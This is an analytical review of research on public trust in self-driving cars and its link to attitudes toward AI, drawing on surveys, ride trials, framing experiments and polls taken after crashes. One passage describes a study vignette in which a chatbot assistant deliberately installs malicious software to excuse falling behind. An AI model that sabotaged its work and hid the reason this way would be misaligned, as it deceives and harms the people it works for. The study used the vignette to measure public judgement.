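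Stability control brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid. It works without the driver switching it on and has been compulsory on new cars in the United States since the 2012 model year, yet the average answer in both groups was close to "never". Respondents who said they had used it were probably those who knew what it was, so the questions seem to have partly measured knowledge of the technology rather than use. People interested in cars or technology may also trust AVs more because of that interest.

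Self-selection is another problem. Owners of cars with advanced assistance may trust it because they have used it, or they may have bought it because they already trusted it. The problem may be smaller among 20-year-olds, many of whom drive a car their parents chose, but they still decide whether to use cruise control. A better study would measure trust before people buy a new car and again some months later, and compare those whose car came with the feature as standard with those whose car lacks it.

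Research that follows drivers over time has found that they relax as they get used to assistance. Streetsblog's *Study* (2020) quotes Ian Reagan, who led one such study, on drivers "getting lulled into a false sense of security over time". His team followed 20 volunteers for about a month, and those whose car could keep itself centered in its lane became more likely to take their hands off the wheel or pay attention to something else.

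The same people changed over the month, so their reasons for choosing a car can't explain the result. But drivers can let go of the wheel without trusting the car. They may stop watching out of boredom, and someone who relies on a system that needs supervision may still be unwilling to ride in a car without a driver. Conversely, someone who has had to grab the wheel when lane-keeping failed on a wet road may distrust all self-driving cars, even though a robotaxi uses a different system.

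Owners don't necessarily understand the technology better, either. Streetsblog's *Study* (2021) reports research involving the market-research company J.D. Power in which 37 per cent of drivers correctly identified what a self-driving car can and can't do, compared with 32 per cent of Tesla owners. Drivers who claimed to know "a great deal about AVs" were less likely than others to answer correctly.

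That casts doubt on studies that link knowledge to favourable attitudes by asking people how much they know. Sanbonmatsu, Strayer and colleagues (2018) found that the consumers who knew least about fully automated vehicles viewed them most negatively. Charness, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *Predictors of Attitudes Toward Autonomous Vehicles*, measured knowledge only by whether 414 US volunteers had heard of the vehicles before the survey. Those who had were more willing to give up control of driving (standardised coefficient 0.20) and less concerned about the vehicles (−0.15), but no more eager to adopt them (0.02). People have often heard of a technology because they are interested in it, so these figures don't show that informing people would change their minds.

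### Whether experience weakens the link with AI

If substitution occurs, feelings about AI should have less effect on the judgements of people with relevant experience. Testing this requires measuring general AI orientation, experience and judgement of self-driving cars in the same people. Kaufman et al., Shariff et al. and Zhang et al. all measured some kind of experience or self-rated skill, but none measured general AI orientation.

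Rafe and Das had data on AI orientation, ratings of AI's driving and driving frequency, which they used to measure experience. They didn't test whether the link between AI orientation and those ratings changes with driving frequency, but the Pew data would allow that test. Judging from the precision of the published estimates, the survey is large enough to detect a fall in the standardised coefficient from 0.29 to about 0.25 for a one-standard-deviation increase in driving frequency. Finding no such fall would be only weak evidence against the idea that specific knowledge replaces general attitudes, because people who drive to work every day learn what driving involves but not how well software does it.

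Sindermann and colleagues found a weaker link for Siri than for self-driving cars, which hints that experience matters, though the two products differ in many ways besides familiarity.

In Shariff and colleagues' percentile survey, people's opinion of their own driving predicted what they demanded of a human driver much better than what they demanded of an AV. Most respondents had presumably never ridden in an AV and may have judged it by their feelings about machines. Respondents who refused to ride in anything less than a perfect machine would produce the same pattern, and their refusal could come from a dislike of AI or a fear of having no one at the wheel.

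## Riding in a driverless car

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40 per cent of adults who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 per cent of those who never had, according to Bishop. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a similar gap from a survey of 8,567 US adults that winter. Seventy-two per cent of people who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 per cent of those who hadn't. These figures are higher than Pew's because they include people who were only "somewhat" comfortable.

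If a ride causes that difference, companies could win over much of the public by offering free rides. But people who already felt comfortable may have been more likely to take a ride.

### How much of the gap a ride could explain

Riders are too few to affect national opinion much. They made up 5 per cent of adults in Pew's survey, and 40 per cent of them were comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of other adults. Of every 100 adults, 2 were therefore comfortable riders and 4.75 were comfortable non-riders. The total, 6.75, rounds to the national figure of 7 per cent.

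Suppose that a quarter of adults had ridden in a driverless car. If riding causes the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders, the national figure would be 25 × 0.40 + 75 × 0.05 = 13.75, or about 14 per cent. That is double the present figure, but still a small minority. If riding causes none of the gap, the national figure would stay at 7 per cent, and the share of riders who are comfortable would fall from 40 to 12 per cent. Of the 20 new riders in every 100 adults, only one would be comfortable if they were typical of people who haven't ridden. Adding the two comfortable riders among the present five makes 3 out of 25.

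Batur and Pendyala's findings are clear evidence of such self-selection. In their study, 18.1 per cent of people with graduate degrees had ridden in an AV, compared with 3.1 per cent of those with some college or an associate degree. Among people aged 25 to 44, 12.8 per cent had ridden in one, compared with 1.1 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have done so. Graduates, younger adults and men were also more comfortable with AVs.

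Even so, self-selection probably doesn't explain everything. If riding had no effect, the 6.75 people in every 100 who were comfortable would all have felt that way beforehand, and 2 of them, or about 30 per cent, would have taken a ride. That is hard to believe when robotaxis served only about a dozen cities. Either rides make some people more comfortable, or people in those cities were unusually comfortable to begin with.

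### Before and after a first ride

Asking the same people before and after a ride avoids comparing groups that already differed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay* with 30 people in Guangzhou who had never been in an AV. Each took a 40-minute trip through city traffic in a commercial Pony.ai taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13).

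The wording of the questions may have inflated the rise. Before the trip, participants rated "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle", and afterwards "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle". Someone can agree with the second statement after one uneventful trip and still doubt that the next will go as well. Two experimenters also rode along, and no comparison group answered twice without riding. The participants were aged 18 to 36, so the result may not apply to older people.

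Wang and colleagues also measured "willingness to pay", although three of the four statements were about using robotaxis without paying extra. This score rose by 0.69 points among the men, with no detectable rise among the women, who numbered only ten. Neither holding a driving licence nor having used driver assistance was related to trust in the taxi.

A ride can improve older people's attitudes too. In *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, Mason, Carney and Gaspar (2022) took people aged 65 and over on a 90-minute shuttle ride. Afterwards, the riders were less suspicious of automated driving, trusted it more and thought it more reliable.

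A bad ride can have the opposite effect. In *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 161 people before and after a trip on a shuttle in Dunedin, Florida. A research assistant on board counted the abrupt stops. The shuttle had an attendant and a top speed of 20 km/h. Participants rated how comfortable they would feel as a passenger, as a pedestrian near the shuttle and as a driver sharing the road with it.

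Abrupt braking worsened attitudes, most of all when people imagined themselves as drivers, which makes sense because a shuttle that stops suddenly is a hazard to the car behind it. Attitudes to sharing the road with the shuttle also worsened more often than attitudes to riding in it. High starting scores can't explain this difference, because participants were less comfortable as drivers and pedestrians than as passengers to begin with, so their attitudes to sharing the road had less room to fall.

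Before the ride, only one participant was "very uncomfortable" as a passenger, whereas 43 per cent of Americans told Pew they would be "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car. The vehicles differ, but the contrast suggests that people who dread AVs rarely volunteer for these trials. The trials therefore can't show how a ride would affect them.

### The Scottish bus trial

The most realistic trial of public transport used full-sized buses on a 22-kilometre route between Edinburgh and Fife, with motorway stretches and speeds of up to 80 km/h. Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues, in *How Autonomous Bus Trials Affect Passengers’ Views*, collected 490 questionnaires from passengers in 2023. About 62 per cent said the technology was better than they had expected, and 71 per cent rated their likelihood of recommending the service at 9 or 10 out of 10. Ninety-five per cent felt the bus drove safely,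 though 26 per cent found its braking too abrupt.

These figures are weak evidence of how far the ride changed anyone's mind. Passengers reported their earlier expectations only after the trip, when a pleasant journey could have changed how they remembered them. People who recalled low expectations were more likely to say the bus had exceeded them, but low expectations are easier to exceed whatever the bus is like. 83 per cent had come to try out the technology, so many were enthusiasts before they boarded.

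The passengers' confidence also depended on the staff. A safety driver sat behind the wheel throughout, and a second employee looked after passengers. Only 38 per cent said they would have felt comfortable with no staff on board. In 2019, 22 per cent of Europeans were comfortable with the idea, so the difference is small given that these passengers had just enjoyed the ride.

People can enjoy a ride in a driverless car and still worry about the technology. In *Evaluating the acceptance of autonomous vehicles in the future*, Madridano Carrasco, Palos Lorite and colleagues (2023) gave 27 volunteers near Madrid a 600-metre ride supervised by an expert driver. All of them called the experience positive and said they would use such a vehicle if they had access to one. Yet 78 per cent were worried about using one, and 41 per cent said the car scared them.

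### Assigning rides at random

None of these trials randomly assigned people to ride or not. The simplest way to do so would be to recruit people willing to ride, give a random half of them a ride this month and the other half a ride next month, and survey everyone in between. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would be due to the ride, but the result would apply only to willing riders.

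A robotaxi company could reach a broader group by sending free-ride vouchers to randomly chosen residents. Researchers would have to compare everyone who received a voucher with everyone who didn't, because comparing only those who used it would reintroduce self-selection. Suppose 30 per cent of recipients ride only because of the voucher, and average comfort is 0.3 points higher among all recipients than among everyone else. If receiving a voucher doesn't itself affect comfort, the average effect of riding on that 30 per cent is 0.3 points divided by their share of recipients (0.3), or one point.

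Pew surveys members of the same panel repeatedly, so it could also ask the February respondents again and see whether those who had since taken their first ride had become more comfortable than those who hadn't.

### Living among robotaxis

Far more people see robotaxis than ride in them. Waymo opened to the public in Los Angeles in November 2024, according to LAist. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, conducted between February and May 2026. Of these residents, 5 per cent had used a robotaxi in the past year and 28 per cent had used a service such as Uber or Lyft. The table shows how many considered each form of transport "safe" or "very safe".

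| | Safe from accidents or injuries | Safe from harassment or crime |
|---|---|---|
| Private vehicle | 27% | highest of all |
| Metro | 23% | 6% |
| Bus | 19% | 12% |
| Uber or Lyft | 12% | 17% |
| Robotaxi | 9% | 23% |

After more than a year among robotaxis, few Los Angeles residents were confident that the cars would not crash. Among those who had never used one, at most 9.5 per cent considered robotaxis safe from accidents, and that figure assumes that no users did. But residents gave low ratings to everything, including their own cars, and the three-point gap between robotaxis and Uber or Lyft could be due to chance. In YouGov's national poll that May, by contrast, far more people trusted the safety of an average human driver than that of a driverless car. Living near robotaxis may have narrowed that gap, but this is only a guess, because the two surveys asked very different questions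 and the Los Angeles survey had no earlier wave for comparison.

A driverless car can appeal to people for reasons unrelated to its driving, such as safety from harassment or crime. Among women, 21 per cent considered robotaxis safe in this respect, compared with 13 per cent for Uber or Lyft. Among men, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent. A woman who dislikes AI may still prefer a robotaxi late at night because it has no driver.

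Other comparisons between places give mixed results. ConsumerAffairs' *Consumers remain skeptical about robotaxis* summarises a 2024 study by the market-research company J.D. Power. In that study, 34 per cent of people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had never ridden in one were confident about fully automated cars, compared with 20 per cent of all people who had never ridden and 76 per cent of riders. But companies launch robotaxis in cities where they expect customers, so residents may already have been more confident before the cars arrived.

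In *Living in a City Where Automated Taxis are Operating and Using Them*, Yin, Cherchi and Nettle (2023) asked people in large Chinese cities to choose between hypothetical taxi trips. They found no differences between people who had used an automated taxi and people who hadn't. Trust helped predict who chose the automated taxi only in cities without automated taxis, while expected enjoyment helped only in cities with them. This is roughly what substitution predicts. But this was not trust in AI as a whole, and an effect can be statistically significant in one group but not another even when its size is similar in both.

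The Los Angeles survey could test this more directly. Many of its respondents had answered questions about AI the year before, and the USC Schaeffer Center has already combined the two sets of answers to study fears about jobs in Hollywood. Combining the AI answers with the robotaxi ratings would show how closely the two are linked among people who see the cars every day.

### Discomfort a year later

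A ride may raise trust that day without changing how the next ride feels. Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, tested 28 people aged 20 to 72 in simulated automated drives and brought them back a year later. Participants squeezed a hand-held lever whenever they felt uncomfortable, harder for greater discomfort. Both visits included the same city drive, with roadworks, red lights and a car cutting in, and an approach to a slow truck on a straight road.

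People who were uncomfortable on the first city drive were mostly uncomfortable on the second, a year later. Participants' average discomfort on the two drives correlated at 0.71, though with so few people the true figure could be between about 0.45 and 0.85. The group's average discomfort at each point of the route was also nearly the same on both drives, even though they had already been through it once without harm.

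Some of this stability may reflect how people used the lever. Seven participants never pressed it during the first city drive, and four of them didn't press it during the second either. Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, so people may also learn less from a safe trip there than from a safe trip on the road.

Initial trust was the most closely related to discomfort of the personal characteristics measured. Before the first drive, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I would trust the driving abilities of an automated vehicle" from 0 to 100. Those who agreed more reported less discomfort, with correlations from −0.24 to −0.53 across the four drives. Affinity for technology correlated more weakly with discomfort, from −0.12 to −0.31, and none of those correlations was distinguishable from zero.

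That ordering fits the principle that specific attitudes best predict specific responses, but 28 people are too few to establish it. Older participants also trusted the vehicle more, so age could explain part of the link between trust and comfort. Beggiato and colleagues suggest that repeated good experiences, such as in one's own automated car, could still reduce discomfort, but their study tested only one earlier visit.

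### Why familiarity might breed trust and contempt

Experience of other kinds of AI may also affect what people think of self-driving cars. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed representative samples of 1,000 US adults in 2018 and again in 2020 about four uses of AI: vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. The 2020 survey scored familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on whether people used AI at home or work, whether they thought they were using algorithms when a service suggested films or music, and how they answered two knowledge questions.

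People more familiar with AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, but not of weapons. Horowitz and colleagues say support for vehicles rose 9 per cent from low to high familiarity, but they seem to have misread their regression coefficient of 0.093. It means that support rose 0.093 points on a four-point scale for each one-point step in familiarity. Support would therefore be nearly half a point higher at a familiarity score of 5 than at 0, though only three people scored 5. The standardised coefficient is probably about 0.1, a third of the 0.293 that Rafe and Das found for AI orientation.

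Using AI accounted for the result, while answers to the knowledge questions predicted nothing. Self-selection could again explain this. The questions may also have been too hard to distinguish between people, as Horowitz and colleagues point out.

The paper's full title says that familiarity breeds both trust and contempt. "Trust" refers to this link and to a second one, between using ride-hailing apps and supporting autonomous vehicles. Support was 42 per cent among people who had never used a ride-hailing app before the pandemic and 63 per cent among those who had used one at least a few times a year. Horowitz and colleagues argue that someone who already lets a stranger drive gives up less by letting software drive. The difference remained when they adjusted for age, education, familiarity with AI and other characteristics, though ride-hailing users may also be more open to new services.

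"Contempt" is the idea that people resist automating tasks they are used to doing themselves and things that affect them personally. The evidence for this is weaker. People without a driving licence were slightly more supportive of autonomous vehicles than people with one (2.52 against 2.37 on the four-point scale), but the difference could be due to chance. Horowitz and colleagues also predicted more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous vehicles, because people do not perform surgery on themselves, but found no such difference.

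In 2020, respondents supported autonomous vehicles more than they wanted to ride in one (2.41 versus 2.19). The same gap appeared for surgery, which hardly any respondents had ever performed, so personal risk explains the gap better than familiarity does.

### Whether a ride changes views of AI

If spillover occurs, a good ride should improve people's opinion of AI as well as of the car. No ride experiment seems to have tested this. Researchers asked riders about the vehicle, the service or automated driving, but none of the trials described above reports a measure of general AI orientation before and after the ride.

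Batur and Pendyala come closest to testing whether riding in an AV changes attitudes toward AI. People who had ridden in one were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. Yet they were just as likely to want a way to take manual control, and to want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. Three-quarters of Americans wanted each of these safeguards. If riding changes attitudes, it seems to raise confidence in the machines without reducing the demand for oversight. But the questions were all about transport, and the riders were self-selected.

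An experiment with chatbots gives some idea of what to expect from riding in a driverless car. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 220 people to have a short conversation with a chatbot or to have none. This was in April 2023, when many people had hardly used one. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and more likely to enjoy it. It also reduced their fear of AI in some concrete fields, such as medicine, but not in more abstract ones, and it didn't change their hopes for what AI could do for society.

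With about 110 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a modest spillover. A robotaxi ride could have more influence than a short chat because passengers' safety depends on the software, or less because many people don't think of a car when they think of AI.

Researchers who randomly assign willing people to ride now or later could test this by adding a few general questions about AI to their survey. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in AI orientation. If they instead gave out vouchers and only 30 per cent of recipients used them, they would need more than 17,000 people per group, because those who never rode would dilute the effect.

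## Experiments that change the wording or report an AI failure

Surveys can show that people who like AI also tend to like self-driving cars, but not how changing someone's view of AI would affect their view of the cars. Experiments can test this, and researchers have tried describing a system in different words and telling people that an AI system has failed. Pollsters have also measured opinion before and after real crashes.

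### "Trustworthy" or "reliable" AI

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested whether a label changes how people judge AI in cars. They recruited volunteers online in June 2024 and analysed the answers of 478. One group read that "trustworthy AI" should obey the law, do the right thing for the right ethical reasons and care about ethical norms. The other read that "reliable AI" should obey the law, be effective and be consistent.

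Everyone then imagined sitting in the driver's seat while AI changed lanes to avoid a traffic jam, parked in a tight space and steered around an obstacle on a rural road. Both groups read the same text apart from the label. After each scenario, participants answered four questions on a five-point scale. The groups gave similar average answers about how much the AI was to blame (3.50 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.52 in the "reliable" group), the AI's accountability (3.47 and 3.53), their confidence in driving with it (3.42 and 3.50) and their confidence in learning to drive with it (3.52 and 3.59).

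None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. The published margins of error are too narrow, because they appear to be calculated as if each person's three ratings came from three different people. Even with corrected margins, a true difference of more than about a quarter of a point is unlikely.

Participants also rated eight statements based on the Technology Acceptance Model. The table gives odds ratios converted from the published coefficients. A ratio above 1 means the "trustworthy" group agreed more.

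| Statement about AI in cars | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| It cares about our well-being | 1.63 | 1.18 to 2.25 |
| Learning to use it would be easy | 1.40 | 1.00 to 1.95 |
| It does not abuse its advantage over users | 1.20 | 0.87 to 1.67 |
| I trust it to serve my best interest | 1.11 | 0.80 to 1.55 |
| I feel positive toward it | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| It would improve how I perform driving tasks | 0.97 | 0.70 to 1.34 |
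| It is competent | 0.96 | 0.69 to 1.33 |
| I would use it | 0.92 | 0.66 to 1.27 |

The clearest effect was on whether people agreed that the AI "cares". The fitted model implies that about 36 per cent of the "trustworthy" group agreed, compared with 26 per cent of the "reliable" group. But the "trustworthy" group had just read that trustworthy AI cares about ethical norms, and had to pick out that statement in an attention check, so some people may simply have repeated it. The effect on ease of use was only just significant, which is weak evidence given that the researchers made 13 comparisons. Perceived usefulness did not change, although the paper's discussion of limitations mistakenly lists it among the ratings that rose.

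Willingness to use the technology did not rise either. About 57 per cent of the "reliable" group agreed that they would use it, and given the margin of error, the other label is unlikely to raise this above 62 per cent. Participants' sex mattered more than the label. A coefficient in Dorsch and Deroy's preprint of the study implies that women's odds of giving a more favourable answer about using the technology were about 0.6 times men's.

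The experiment doesn't show that attitudes to AI in cars are fixed, because both labels were positive and no group read a criticism or an unlabelled description. The human also stayed in the driver's seat, so the result may not apply to driverless cars. The experiment doesn't favour any of the three explanations of the link between the two attitudes, because Dorsch and Deroy didn't measure whether either label changed anyone's view of AI in general.

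Information about the vehicles themselves can change trust a great deal. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), researchers gave about 70 people different information about the risks of AVs. This information accounted for about 43 per cent of the variance in their trust immediately afterwards. It had no detectable effect on how risky they later judged the automated driving to be, but errors by the vehicle had a large effect. The effect of such information on trust may therefore fade once people see how the car drives.

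Aasvik and colleagues, by contrast, found that information meant to make people more favourable to shared AVs had no effect. Perhaps it is easier to frighten people about a vehicle than to reassure them.

### The word "AI"

Many surveys about self-driving cars never mention AI. If the word puts people off, a question's wording could create or hide a link between attitudes toward AI and attitudes toward self-driving cars.

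Wording does affect how people judge some software. In 2022 Markus Langer and colleagues reported two experiments, with about 1,000 people in total, in which they described the same decision-making systems using terms such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "computer program". The term affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them. Nanna Inie and colleagues, whose work Dorsch and Deroy cite, found in 2024 that people did not generally trust AI products more when the description made them sound human. That experiment varied how human the software sounded, not whether it was called AI.

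For cars, the nearest evidence is Sindermann and colleagues' small control survey, in which leaving out any mention of AI made no clear difference to the link between attitudes toward AI and attitudes toward self-driving cars. A better test would measure everyone's AI orientation, then some days later describe the same driverless car to some people as "driven by AI" and to others as "automated". It would need to compare how strongly AI orientation predicts comfort in each group, because average comfort could hide an effect. If the word "AI" raised comfort by half a point among the half of people who like AI and lowered it by half a point among the rest, the average would not change. Substitution predicts a stronger link when the description mentions AI, at least among people who wouldn't otherwise have thought of it. If technological optimism explains both attitudes, the word should make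 little difference to the link.

### From one failed algorithm to the next

After a robotaxi crash, people could think worse of the company, of all self-driving cars or of AI. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied such generalisations in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. All the experiments dealt with government services rather than vehicles.

In one experiment, participants read a news story in which either an algorithm or a person working for the state of Arkansas had drastically cut a disabled woman's hours of home care. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or person was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap, about a third of a standard deviation, was almost the same in two further experiments, one with a nationally representative sample and one with people who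 worked or had trained in technology.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. In an experiment, 502 participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people doing the same job at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap in expected errors. People who scored well on a 16-question test about AI generalised just as much as those who scored badly.

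The researchers then told some participants that the states' algorithms came from different contractors and had very little in common. The expected-error rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. This information nearly gave participants the answer, but it should have made less difference if they had simply disliked algorithms.

These experiments compare a failed algorithm with a failed person, but they have no group that read about an algorithm that worked. Without one, the researchers can't rule out that some participants expected the Kentucky algorithm to make mistakes whatever had happened in Arkansas. In several experiments they reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by telling everyone that 35 to 40 per cent of such calculations are wrong.

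Generalising from one failure can also be sensible. If a robotaxi fails to recognise a pedestrian, every other car with the same software may have the same fault, whereas one taxi driver's sleepiness gives little reason to worry about other drivers. The inference is weaker for cars that run another company's software.

Longoni and colleagues also tested companies, in an experiment with 299 people. Participants expected errors from a second algorithm after the first failed (5.14) more than they expected errors from a second company after the first failed (4.21). The rivals of a robotaxi company that has a crash may not benefit from this difference, because participants assumed that humans had made the company's decisions, and people are unlikely to assume that about a driverless car.

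The effect disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. The rating was then 4.30, compared with 5.39 when the algorithm decided alone. Participants may just have expected the person to catch mistakes. If the result carries over to vehicles, a robotaxi crash should damage trust in driver assistance less than trust in other robotaxis.

The results support the idea that people treat different AI systems as members of one group, which both substitution and spillover require. They don't show how wide that group is, because the second algorithm always did much the same job as the first. In one experiment, only people with at least moderate discomfort with new technology held the failure against the second algorithm more than against a second person. This also fits a shared cause, since feelings about technology in general may influence how far people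 generalise.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the comparison that Longoni and colleagues lacked. Participants read about a chatbot or human office assistant that either did its work normally or deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The chatbot's misconduct raised participants' rating of how likely chatbot assistants in general were to act immorally from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. The human's misconduct raised the rating of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly, which conflicts with Longoni and colleagues' finding that people generalise more from algorithms.

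In a second experiment, with 684 people, the researchers gave the assistant a name and asked about "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". The misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs, but not of humans. Of the experiments on failure described here, this one best supports spillover, because one system's behaviour changed moral judgements of AI as a whole. But the researchers did not ask about vehicles, and few people would think that a car misjudged a junction on purpose.

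Some failures probably damage public opinion of self-driving cars more than others. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes research in which people read too much into an AI's failures at tasks that humans find easy. A robotaxi that drives into a closed-off construction site, as Waymo's cars did near Burlingame, may therefore look incompetent at everything, even if it avoids collisions that most drivers would have.

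### Blaming the machine or the company

In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants judged the same accidents with either an AV or a human driver. In five of six scenarios, they blamed the AV more and trusted it less. Because the facts were identical, the difference must have come from views participants already held. These could have been views of AI in general, as substitution predicts, or of AVs in particular. The sixth scenario sharply reversed the pattern, and the researchers connect such judgements to how capable people believe AVs to be, which favours the explanation based on views of AVs.

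Companies may escape some of the blame when their software fails. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021), cited by Longoni and colleagues, found that consumers judge a brand less harshly when an algorithm causes harm than when a human does, because they hold the algorithm less responsible. Together with the experiments on government services, this suggests that an AI failure could hurt its maker less, and other makers more, than a human error would. Nobody in those experiments judged a car, so the evidence is only suggestive for self-driving vehicles.

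### Before and after a crash

The best-documented case is a pair of fatal crashes in March 2018. On 18 March an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Five days later a Tesla with its driver-assistance system on hit a highway median in California, killing its driver. *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (Morning Consult, 2018) reports polls of about 2,200 adults each, taken in January and just after the crashes. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) gives AAA's figures for the same period. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) analyses 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes.

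| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars are less safe than human drivers (Morning Consult) | 36% | 50% |
| Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers (Morning Consult) | 33% | 27% |
| Drivers too afraid to ride in one (AAA) | 63% | 73% |
| Tweets on self-driving technology that were negative (Penmetsa and colleagues) | 14% | 46% |
| Tweets on Uber that were negative (Penmetsa and colleagues) | 19% | 30% |

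The 14-point rise in "less safe" answers is far too large to be due to chance. At most six points can have come from people who had thought the cars safer, so most of the rise came from people who had seen no difference or had no opinion.

These polls had no comparison group, so the crashes may not explain the whole drop in trust. Reports that Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users came out on 17 March, the day before Herzberg's death. Anger at technology companies could have been a shared cause that lowered trust in their cars as well.

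Sentiment on Twitter seems to have worsened more toward the technology than toward Uber. But many tweets about Uber concern ordinary rides, which dilutes any effect on sentiment toward the company, and a tweet that merely reports the death may be counted as negative. Different people may also have tweeted before and after the death, so the analysis can't show that anyone changed their mind.

News of a fatal Tesla crash had less effect. In surveys by the consultancy AlixPartners, interest in self-driving fell by only about three points after the news, while awareness of the technology rose by about ten (Fortune, 2016). With about 1,500 respondents, the three-point fall could be due to chance.

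In the middle of a 2021 poll, Morning Consult told respondents about Tesla crashes and the federal investigation into them. Trust in AVs rose one point, within the margin of error, according to a passage quoted in Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe*. Many respondents had probably heard the news already, and people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to reverse it a few minutes later.

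It is unclear how long the 2018 effect lasted. In a later AAA survey, reported in AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, 71 per cent of respondents were still afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. AAA's figure was 54 per cent by 2021, which looks like a recovery if the questions were comparable. But in March 2022 around half of adults still thought AVs were less safe than ordinary cars, according to Morning Consult's *For Autonomous Vehicles, Safety and Trust Remain Major Obstacles* (2022). Later crashes may have kept that figure high.

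### Other companies' cars, and AI as a whole

The 2018 polls asked about self-driving cars in general, so people evidently held the crashes against more than the two companies involved. A cycling organisation's 2019 survey of cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh asked more directly how the death in Arizona had changed their opinion about sharing the road with AVs. Of the 726 people whose responses were analysed in *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change* (Ogungbire and Pulugurtha, 2023), 263 (36 per cent) said their opinion had become more negative, 442 reported no change and 21 said it had become more positive.

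People's own accounts of how they changed are not very reliable, and those who already opposed AVs may have used the question to say so again. Still, judging from the published counts, 43 per cent of those who knew little or only something about the technology reported becoming more negative, compared with 30 per cent of those who called themselves mostly or extremely familiar with it. The share was almost the same among those who had cycled alongside an AV (36 per cent) and those who hadn't (38 per cent). The difference by familiarity fits substitution if knowledge stops people from generalising, but enthusiasts also tend to learn more about the technology.

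None of this evidence establishes whether one company's crash lowers trust in a particular rival. After a fatal Tesla crash in April 2021, YouGov found that Tesla's "Buzz" score, which records whether people have heard good or bad things about a brand, fell from 9.8 to −2.6 in about a week. The drop confirms that the news reached people, but comparable scores for other carmakers would be needed to show whether the crash hurt them too.

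The crash polls included no questions about AI either, so they aren't evidence of spillover from cars to AI. De Freitas (2025), writing in *Harvard Business Review*, advises managers that consumers lose trust in other AI systems after one fails, citing an accident involving the robotaxi company Cruise as an example. Manoli and colleagues' results make that plausible. But the half of Morning Consult's respondents who thought poorly of self-driving cars' safety in 2018 may never have connected the cars with AI.

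### Changing the view of AI without mentioning cars

The best test of substitution would be to change people's general view of AI with material unrelated to cars and then ask them about cars. None of the experiments described here did this, though Schmidt and colleagues did part of it by showing that a short chat with a chatbot made people less afraid of AI in fields such as medicine.

Such an experiment could randomly assign people to read one of four texts:

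- a report on harm done by AI, such as faked voices used in scams
- a report on AI doing good, such as finding tumours that doctors had missed
- an equally upsetting report with no AI in it, to separate a change in the view of AI from a change in mood
- a neutral text about something else

Some days later, in a seemingly unrelated survey, participants would say how comfortable they would feel in a driverless car and how well AI drives compared with a human. They would complete a scale of general attitudes to AI only afterwards, so that it couldn't remind them of AI while they were thinking about cars. They would also rate a new technology that doesn't use AI, such as a heat pump. If views of heat pumps changed as much as views of cars, the texts would have affected attitudes to technology in general.

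Researchers could compare the result directly with the surveys. Suppose the harmful report lowers AI orientation by 0.3 standard deviations relative to the upsetting report without AI, and lowers comfort in a driverless car by 0.06. If the text affects comfort only by changing people's view of AI, lowering AI orientation by one standard deviation lowers comfort by 0.06 / 0.3, or 0.2 standard deviations. A figure near zero would mean that the survey link comes from a shared cause or from spillover. If substitution occurs, the effect should also be larger among people who know little about the cars, so researchers should measure that knowledge before participants read a text.

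The experiment would need to be large. If Rafe and Das's coefficient of 0.293 were entirely causal, a change of 0.3 in AI orientation would change the rating of AI's driving by only about 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 80 per cent probability would take roughly 2,000 people per group. A small pilot should first check that the texts change people's view of AI.

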